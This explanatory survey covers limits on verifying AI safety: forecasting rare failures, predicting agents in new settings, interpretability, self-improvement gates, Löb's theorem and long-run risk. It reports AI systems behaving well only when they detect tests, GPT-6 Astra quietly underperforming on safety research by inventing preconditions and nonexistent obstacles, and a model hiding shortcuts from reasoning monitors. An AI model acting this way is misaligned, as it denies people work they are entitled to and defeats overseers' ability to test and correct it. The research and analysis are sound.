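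To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst result from up to 90,000. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a minority missed by far more. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

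The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that assigned the model a job, such as medical assistant. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the model favour the bad option.

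The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later prompts. If attackers invent a new kind of trick, the ten highest scores from the old kind can't be used to predict how it will perform. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum asked for safety forecasts with a provable margin of error, but this method's margin has only been measured. Still, a forecaster who is usually within a factor of ten can distinguish a failure expected once a day from one expected once a century.

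### From one setting to another

Forecasting becomes harder when the setting itself changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a setting where nobody has watched it. They make four assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of rules for how each thing depends on others.
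- The agent is *grounded*. In the setting where observers watched it, its beliefs about the effects of each decision were correct.
- It always makes the decision that its model rates highest.
- Observers know what the agent is trying to maximise and have data on the results of every decision.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise recoveries. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients have good blood pressure and 60 have poor blood pressure. The probabilities in the example then give these results:

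| If all 100 patients received | Recoveries among the 40 | Recoveries among the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 20 |

Doctors now start giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. This changes nothing for the first 40 patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so the AI could predict that anywhere from none to all of them would recover. It could therefore predict between 20 and 80 recoveries from A and between 40 and 100 from B.

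These ranges overlap, so observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues write out two complete causal models that fit all the data. In one, the AI expects 20 recoveries from A and 80 from B, and chooses B. In the other, it expects 80 from A and 40 from B, and chooses A. Watching it treat more patients in the original setting would not help observers predict its choice.

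Different data could settle the question. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and A cured 40 of those 90 while B cured 80. Even if the AI believed that A would cure all of the other ten and B none, it would expect 50 recoveries from A and 80 from B, so observers could be sure it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that when a change fixes some variable at a known value, observers can rule out a decision if and only if its best case is worse than some other decision's worst case.

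Relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges. In the original example, the AI might believe that B would lead to as many as 40 fewer recoveries than A. If its beliefs about the original setting can also be slightly wrong, with an error of up to 0.1 on a standard measure, that figure rises to about 55. If observers know that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, they can't rule out any decision, whatever data they have. Observing the AI in more settings narrows the ranges.

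Observers learn even less about some of the agent's other beliefs. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if, by its own model, a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that no record of the agent's behaviour can show that it doesn't meet this definition, or that it nearly does. Behaviour constrains beliefs about harm somewhat more. In the example, out of every 100 patients, B cures all of the first 40, and A cures only 20 of the other 60. The AI may therefore believe that B fails some patients whom A would have cured, but at most 20 in every 100.

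These are limits on what people can infer from behaviour alone. A developer who has a copy of the AI can show it simulated patients who take the second drug and record what it chooses, which turns the new setting into an observed one. The theorem then applies only to changes that nobody has simulated. Developers can also examine how the AI reaches its choices, and Bellot and colleagues present their results as a reason to study AI systems' world models directly.

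### Systems that behave well only when tested

Simulated patients are useful only if the AI treats them as it would treat real ones. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on some signal that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The central argument can be put in four steps:

1. Imagine an agent that always follows the rules.
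2. Imagine a second agent that follows them whenever the signal indicates a test, and otherwise breaks them.
3. During a test, both agents receive the same prompts and the same signal, so they give the same answers with the same probabilities.
4. No method that uses only the test results can therefore determine which agent the testers have.

The argument assumes that an agent like the second is possible and that testers see only behaviour. To show that such an agent is possible, Santos-Grueiro built one by ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It complied perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of a test, but behaved differently when they only implied one. Removing the explicit signs exposed this difference, which suggests a remedy.

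Santos-Grueiro's definition counts an agent as evaluation-aware if the signal correlates at all with testing, but hiding a fault completely requires a much stronger correlation. If the second agent mistook one test in a hundred for real use and broke the rules each time, a thousand tests would have a more than 99.99% chance of catching it. The two agents are indistinguishable only if the second recognises every test.

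Present models recognise many tests but apparently not all of them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of whether six models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. If the models wrote down every suspicion they had, they quite often missed a test or mistook real use for one. They may also notice more than they write. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative.

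Santos-Grueiro still sees value in behavioural tests because they find real faults and put an upper limit on how often a fault can occur under the conditions tested. To establish more than that, testers need evidence from inside the system.

### Finding and changing internal states

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called its *activations*. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so interpretability researchers look for *features*, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or an insult. A *circuit* is a set of features or other components that work together to produce some behaviour.

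In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of circuits in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the calculations of some of the model's layers using millions of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
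3. Discard the weak contributions, which leaves a diagram small enough for a person to read.
4. Use the diagram to predict what will happen if a feature is stronger or weaker, then make that change in the original model.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could have identified the state as Texas first. The diagram included features for Texas. If the model used them, replacing them with the features for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did.

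In another experiment, the model wrote rhyming couplets. The diagram suggested that it chose the rhyming word before it began the second line. To test this, the researchers waited until the end of the first line and then inserted features for a different word. Across 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending in the new word about 70% of the time.

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey's team found the diagrams satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the second network replaced the corresponding parts of the model, the most probable next token stayed the same in only about half of cases. The method also didn't explain how attention selects the parts of the text to draw on. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse.

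Other research focuses more on predicting a model's behavior than on explaining it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user. They averaged the activations when the model showed the trait and when it didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. Next, they fine-tuned two small open models on many datasets. The further this training moved a model along the direction, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterward, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The shift accounts for about 58% to 94% of the variation between the trained models.

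Researchers could also examine a dataset before training and estimate which traits it would strengthen. This is evidence against the claim that irreducibility prevents people from using interpretability to forecast behaviour. However, the forecast was of a general tendency, and nobody could have used it to predict the model's next sentence.

Researchers have also used internal states to address the problem that Santos-Grueiro describes. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns that were active when the model recognised a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The ordinary test results could not have revealed this, because the model had recognised those tests. The check depends on finding the right patterns, so it would miss any other way of recognising tests that the researchers had not discovered.

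### The cost of finding a circuit

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many questions about circuits in simple feed-forward networks are intractable in the worst case. One such question is which components form the smallest set that can reproduce a given behaviour by itself. A network with 1,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, and no known method avoids an exponential search in every case. Several of these questions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is good enough.

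They also proved that some more modest questions are easy. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that reproduces the model's answer to one prompt but would stop doing so if any single component were removed. The researcher can start with all 1,000 components, try removing each in turn, and repeat until no single component can be removed. This takes at most about 500,000 runs. The result may not be the smallest possible circuit, since removing several components together might still preserve the answer.

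In practice, these theorems have so far constrained researchers less than the shortcomings of their tools have. Lindsey's team didn't look for the smallest circuit. The limits on their work were the share of the calculation that their second network failed to reproduce and the hours people spent reading diagrams. The complexity results matter more to anyone who wants to certify that a circuit is complete, for example that no other route through the model leads to a dangerous answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

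### A fault whose cause OpenAI did not find

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported a fault in GPT-6 Astra that nobody had forecast. OpenAI first noticed it on 20 August, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Employees who used Astra for safety research complained that it added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project evaluating whether models commit sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

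To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both versions.

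OpenAI then removed certain attempts from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt was therefore associated with poor work, even when Astra never wrote that it had decided to hold back. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work, but the gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which fits that explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who thinks the model finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety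 research strategically, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

OpenAI looked for a cause in training and found several clues. The gap grew from close to zero to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in that stage tended to rate secretly reduced help above both open refusal and full help. Separately, fine-tuning on one dataset made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was permitted to do. But OpenAI could not show that the grader or the dataset was responsible.

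In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to early training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning did not seem to be the source, which makes the puzzle harder. Astra may be an exception, or reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency it learned at an earlier stage.

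OpenAI's researchers removed the gap by taking the change in weights that the suspect dataset had produced and subtracting it from the finished model. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks. This doesn't identify the cause of the gap, and OpenAI doesn't normally adjust models in this way, but it does show that people can correct a behaviour they don't fully understand.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, takes the episode as a sign that developers have "no idea what's going on in there" and should back off. Given the clues, this overstates developers' ignorance, but he has an important point, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour and people discovered it by noticing that their own work was going badly. A subtler fault, or one in work that nobody was checking, might have lasted much longer.

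Neither the surprise nor the missing explanation supports an impossibility claim, which would require a cause that no investigation could find. OpenAI had been looking for only 11 weeks. The obvious next experiments are expensive but ordinary, such as repeating the training without the suspect grader, without the suspect dataset and without both. Sol's results also show that large language models don't necessarily have the fault.

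### A penalty on written reasoning

Much of OpenAI's evidence came from what Astra wrote while it worked. That evidence is incomplete even when nobody interferes with it. Exame describes an April 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

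Reading a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame also reports that OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why this happened or state how many records were compared. In other experiments, according to Exame, the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed.

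Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning worse evidence of its behavior. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become more honest.

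Anthropic has made similar mistakes, repeatedly training against its models' written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training can make a model's deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models may inherit this tendency if developers train them on the affected models' reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

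The cause in Google's case is known. Baker's team at OpenAI had reported the same effect in 2025, so developers could have predicted the result if they had known about the error. They failed to keep track of what the training process rewarded, and engineers can reduce such failures with better checks.

The loss may still be hard to make up for. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak told Transformer that the ability to monitor written reasoning has "no good substitute now". Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had another way to recognise them. If a model's actions look the same whether or not it is cheating, its written reasoning may be the only evidence developers know how to read, and a penalty like this one can teach the model to leave that evidence out.

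## Whether a guarantee can last as the system and its surroundings change

Google's misapplied penalty changed what a model's written reasoning revealed, so anyone who had studied the model before that training run would have been wrong about it afterwards. Proofs are limited in the same way, because a proof about a program covers only that program, and an AI system that learns, receives updates or rewrites its own code soon becomes a different program. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can extend a safety certificate across such changes, unless the system has stopped changing in any way that matters.

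### A theorem about the next version

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, he represents self-modification as a computable function Φ. It takes the number of any program and returns the number of that program's next version. He sets three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
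- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Φ *preserves* a program's status if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status:

1. By the first condition, the answer depends only on the function the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies to the question.
2. For the program that never outputs anything, the answer is yes, because it is unsafe and stays unsafe.
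3. For the safe program with an unsafe next version, the answer is no.
4. The answer therefore differs between programs, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always find it.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even when people know that the current one is. He also concludes that a safety certificate can last only if, from some point on, the system always computes the same function. He calls such a system narrow, so in his view no system can be both general and certified to stay safe.

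The first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example refutes it. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the next version of any program answers no input except possibly 0. No next version is safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right about the next version. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0. Its next version, given input 0, runs the old program on input 1 and answers 0 if that run finishes. Someone can know that the current program is safe and still be unable to tell whether the next version will be, because that depends on whether the old program finishes on input 1, where it may carry out any calculation.

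### Changing forever and staying provably safe

The second conclusion has a simple counterexample. Let a program be safe if it always answers with an even number. Suppose Φ adds 2 to all of a program's answers, except that it replaces any program that answers 0 to input 0 with one that always answers 1. This Φ meets all three conditions. If the first version always answers 2, the next always answers 4, the one after that always answers 6, and so on. The system never stops changing, but a two-line proof shows that every version is safe.

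Engineers can use the same reasoning for more capable systems. If a filter cut off each output at 100 characters, a system could replace its model every day and the limit would still hold, as long as nothing the system did could alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, but adds that the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. How much it loses depends on which changes they allow.

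He also points out that verification takes time, so a system that switches to its new version at once will act for a while without a certificate. But the system can avoid this by running the old version until the check is finished.

He also doesn't think a second AGI could supervise the first. Like Ellen, he argues that a strong enough supervisor would need its own supervisor, and he adds that a weaker one would miss some violations. But his proof about weaker supervisors covers those that look only at a system's outputs on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that instead checks proofs about the system's code can be much weaker than the system, just as the programs that checked the Riemann proof could not have found it.

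### Gates for updates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automated gates that accept or reject each update a system proposes. They prove that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong, like the programs Pérez-Acle built to defeat checkers.

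The theorem also applies to a gate that tosses coins. If such a gate had at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each update, someone could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more probable verdict. This would produce a gate that was always right, which the theorem rules out.

If the gate judges updates by tests with a time limit, it can always determine which version scores better. But the scores can then rise while the system gets worse, as Moser and colleagues show with a construction that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the first version solves all ten but takes too long, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task to score a point but unable to solve another. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the system can solve only five of the ten tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have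 revealed the loss.

A gate can instead require a proof that each update is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that if the proof system is sound, such a gate has the same weakness as Pérez-Acle's sound rulebooks and fails to approve infinitely many good updates.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a complete system around this kind of gate. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own software, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, which measures how well the machine is doing. It improves itself in three steps:

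1. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software, together with possible proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a certain rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the software alone.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

If the system leaves its software alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the original search method.

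He accepts that the machine has to ignore useful rewrites if it can't prove they are useful, and replies that humans couldn't do much about those either. This reply is too hasty, because developers constantly adopt changes without proof because they do well in tests.

The proof is also only as good as the utility function. If the function counted only profit, the machine might prove that it should remove an expensive safety check.

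### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

Before a Gödel machine installs a new version of itself that also acts on proofs, it has to establish that the new version's proofs will be trustworthy. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the natural argument for this, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The argument is that the new version reasons much as the current one does, and the current one's reasoning is sound, so the new version's reasoning is sound too.

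Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let *p* be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if *T* proves "if *T* can prove *p*, then *p* is true", then *T* also proves *p* itself. It follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* can prove *p*, then *p* is true".
2. Add the axiom "*p* is false" to *T*. The larger system proves that *T* can't prove *p*.
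3. If *T* can't prove *p*, then adding "*p* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. The larger system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent. Adding "*p* is false" to *T* therefore does cause a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *p*.

A system that could prove that everything it proves is true would prove every statement, including false ones. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. A system that proved "if I can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

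Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in 2013. Suppose agent *A* wants to build a smarter agent *B*, which will act only after proving in a formal system *T* that its action is safe. *A* also reasons in *T*. *A* knows that *B* will have a proof for everything it does, but to conclude that *B* will be safe, *A* also needs the premise "if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, *A* can prove this premise only for actions that it can prove safe itself. *A* would have to examine all of *B*'s possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter agent.

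This problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, arises when a system has to prove for itself that a successor's future proofs will be right, for example because the system is allowed to replace the gate. It doesn't affect every change that comes with a proof. If designers build a new version so that it can't write outside one folder, the proof of that limit is about the version's code, not about whether *T* is trustworthy. People can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the gate outside the system and trusting *T* for their own reasons, as mathematicians trust the axioms they use.

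### Ways round the obstacle

*A* can prove that a sufficiently weak proof system is trustworthy, so it could give *B* a weaker one than its own. But each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, as Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains.

Limiting the length of *B*'s proofs doesn't help much. *A* could check every proof up to the limit, but then it would already have done *B*'s work. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

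Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard assumptions about an agent's beliefs: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything the logic can prove. These assumptions, combined with self-referential sentences, lead to Löb's theorem. The paper presents two logics that avoid the theorem, so an agent using either one has to give up some of the reasoning that these assumptions allow.

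Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, replace proof with probability, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. The proof has two main assumptions, which are that the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour and that its separate decisions don't interfere with each other.

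Demski and colleagues admit that their theorem relies too heavily on the assumption about separate decisions, which amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The theorem also addresses only stability, not safety, since an agent with harmful goals could meet both assumptions and have no incentive to change.

Reasoning with probabilities may not completely remove the obstacle either. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the problems Gödel found also arose in early probabilistic logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a weaker requirement, that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period.

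In his book, Hibbard objects more broadly to agents that rely on proof, because their proofs about the environment start from assumed probabilities and so are no more reliable than statistics. He is right about proofs of what happens in the world, but a proof about what a program computes doesn't depend on assumed probabilities.

### Rare failures and many actions

If each action has a probability *p* of failing and the actions are independent, the chance that *n* actions produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. With a one-in-a-million failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after a million actions and 95% after three million. To keep that chance below 1% over a million actions, the failure rate has to be about one in 100 million.

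Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case, a million copies all fail together or not at all. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of any failure is then also only one in a million, but that failure would involve every copy.

Testers instead have to estimate *p*, the chance of failure on each trial, from what they observe. Suppose *n* independent trials produce no failure. The largest *p* that would still give a 5% chance of this result satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After a million trials without a failure, this upper limit is three in a million, and at that rate the next million actions would have a 95% chance of including a failure.

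No number of trials can bring the upper limit on a system's failure rate down to zero, and the trials count only for the version and conditions tested. If a company changes its model every week and runs 10,000 trials on each version, those trials alone can never rule out a failure rate of three in 10,000 for the current version. To do better, the company needs a reason to think that results from earlier versions still apply.

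### Safety in perpetuity

The chance of never having a catastrophe depends on how the risk changes over time. Let *r*ₙ be the risk of a catastrophe in year *n* if none has happened before. The chance that one never happens is the infinite product (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…. If every year's risk is below 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

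| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in 500 years | In a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0 |
| One in a million every year | 99.95% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The risks add up to a finite total, 2%, only in the last row. In the third row they fall every year, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

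Any constant risk, however small, therefore makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. This supports the claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI forever, but the same is true of dams, laboratories that store dangerous viruses, and anything else with a constant risk. We can also infer little from it about any period that people plan for. If Ellen's practical standard of safety for about 500 years allows a 1% chance of extinction, a constant yearly risk of about one in 50,000 would meet it.

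Showing that the risk is this low is much harder. By the 3/*n* rule, showing it from operating history would take about 150,000 years without a catastrophe, added up over many independent systems. People would instead have to rely on knowledge of how the system works. They would also need to know whether the risk was falling, and Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sustaining machinery implies that it would rise.

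*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the infinite product to gates that accept or reject a system's changes to itself. The gate's risks of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the expected number of improvements it accepts must grow without limit. The finite total only makes the chance of permanent safety greater than zero, although Scrivens writes that it makes the system "almost surely safe".

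The two requirements usually conflict when a gate scores changes and the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap. The gate has to keep getting stricter to keep the total risk finite. For example, if its risk falls in proportion to 1/*n*², it will accept only a limited number of improvements on average, even if it runs forever.

Scrivens also calculates that, in a million reviews with a total risk of 1, such a gate would approve at most about 87 of a million safe changes, compared with 500,000 for a sound verifier that approves half of them. With that total risk, the gate would still have about a 63% chance of letting through at least one of a million unsafe changes.

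The figure of 87 comes from assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the curves were four standard deviations apart, the same formula would give about 226,000. But in the three systems Scrivens measured, the two sets of scores were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

Scrivens's sound verifier approves a change to a system known to behave safely only if the change is too small to make it behave unsafely. In a test on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it approved 35% of the safe changes. Its risk was zero only if Scrivens had correctly estimated how sharply the model responds to changes in its weights. The system can keep changing under this verifier, but it can't move far from its starting point until someone proves that a new starting point is safe.

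### Safety as continuing work

A guarantee can also stop being useful even when the system stays the same. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new disease then emerges that depends on a similar kind of binding, and the same help could now be used to make a weapon. No check made before the disease appeared could have taken it into account.

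The standard of good behaviour can also change, partly because of AI. If people who talk to AI systems every day gradually come to accept AI making more decisions on its own, the systems will have changed the values people judge them by.

Großmann therefore holds that nobody can give a general guarantee of alignment across open-ended use, and that AI safety is continuing work, not a problem to solve once. He doesn't think making failures rare is enough, because rare failures add up over millions of uses, a system that copies itself can spread one failure widely, and competition may favour systems that behave worse. He also considers *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a specification of safety and a verifier to quantify the risk. He replies that its guarantees depend on the model of the world being accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in a changing environment.

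This is a good argument against certifying a system once and then leaving it alone. It is a weaker argument against trying to make failures rare, because whether they are rare enough depends on both the failure rate and the number of dangerous actions the system takes. A failure rate of one in 100 million is too high for a system that takes a billion dangerous actions, but may be acceptable for one that takes a thousand.

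Großmann wants people to keep monitoring how AI affects society and reconsidering which uses need restrictions. For example, if AI agents began to flood a public consultation with comments, developers and the institution running the consultation should respond together. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand to stop AI development until alignment is solved, because waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people need now. But the lack of a permanent solution doesn't show that continued monitoring and adjustment will be enough, and if they aren't, the case for stopping gets stronger.

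### Bounded risk and the missing second trial

Other fields of engineering manage without proof that a system will never fail. Aviation regulators, for example, generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

Engineers can't establish that through test flights, because they would need three billion hours of flying without such a failure, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can keep the aircraft flying, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. People who accept bounded risk from aircraft can reasonably ask why AI should have to meet a stricter standard.

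One answer is that these calculations only work if the parts have known failure rates and fail independently. Developers can measure how often a language model fails in a test, but it may fail at a different rate in use. A second model that checks the first may share its blind spots, especially if both learned from similar data.

The other answer is that nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Flying has become safer partly because investigators look for the cause of a crash and airlines correct the same fault in other aircraft. Soares and Fallenstein make a related point. Engineers can now fix an AI system by shutting it down and changing its code, but a system smarter than people might obtain other hardware or create more agents before anyone noticed the fault, and it might have reasons to resist the repair. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that extensive testing is not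 enough and that people also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well.

This is a strong reason to demand a much lower risk, and to demand evidence that the risk is that low without waiting for the catastrophe. It doesn't show that certainty is necessary, because people can also learn from smaller failures if those come first and leave time to act. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research was a failure of this kind, because it did limited damage and the model did nothing to stop OpenAI from studying it.
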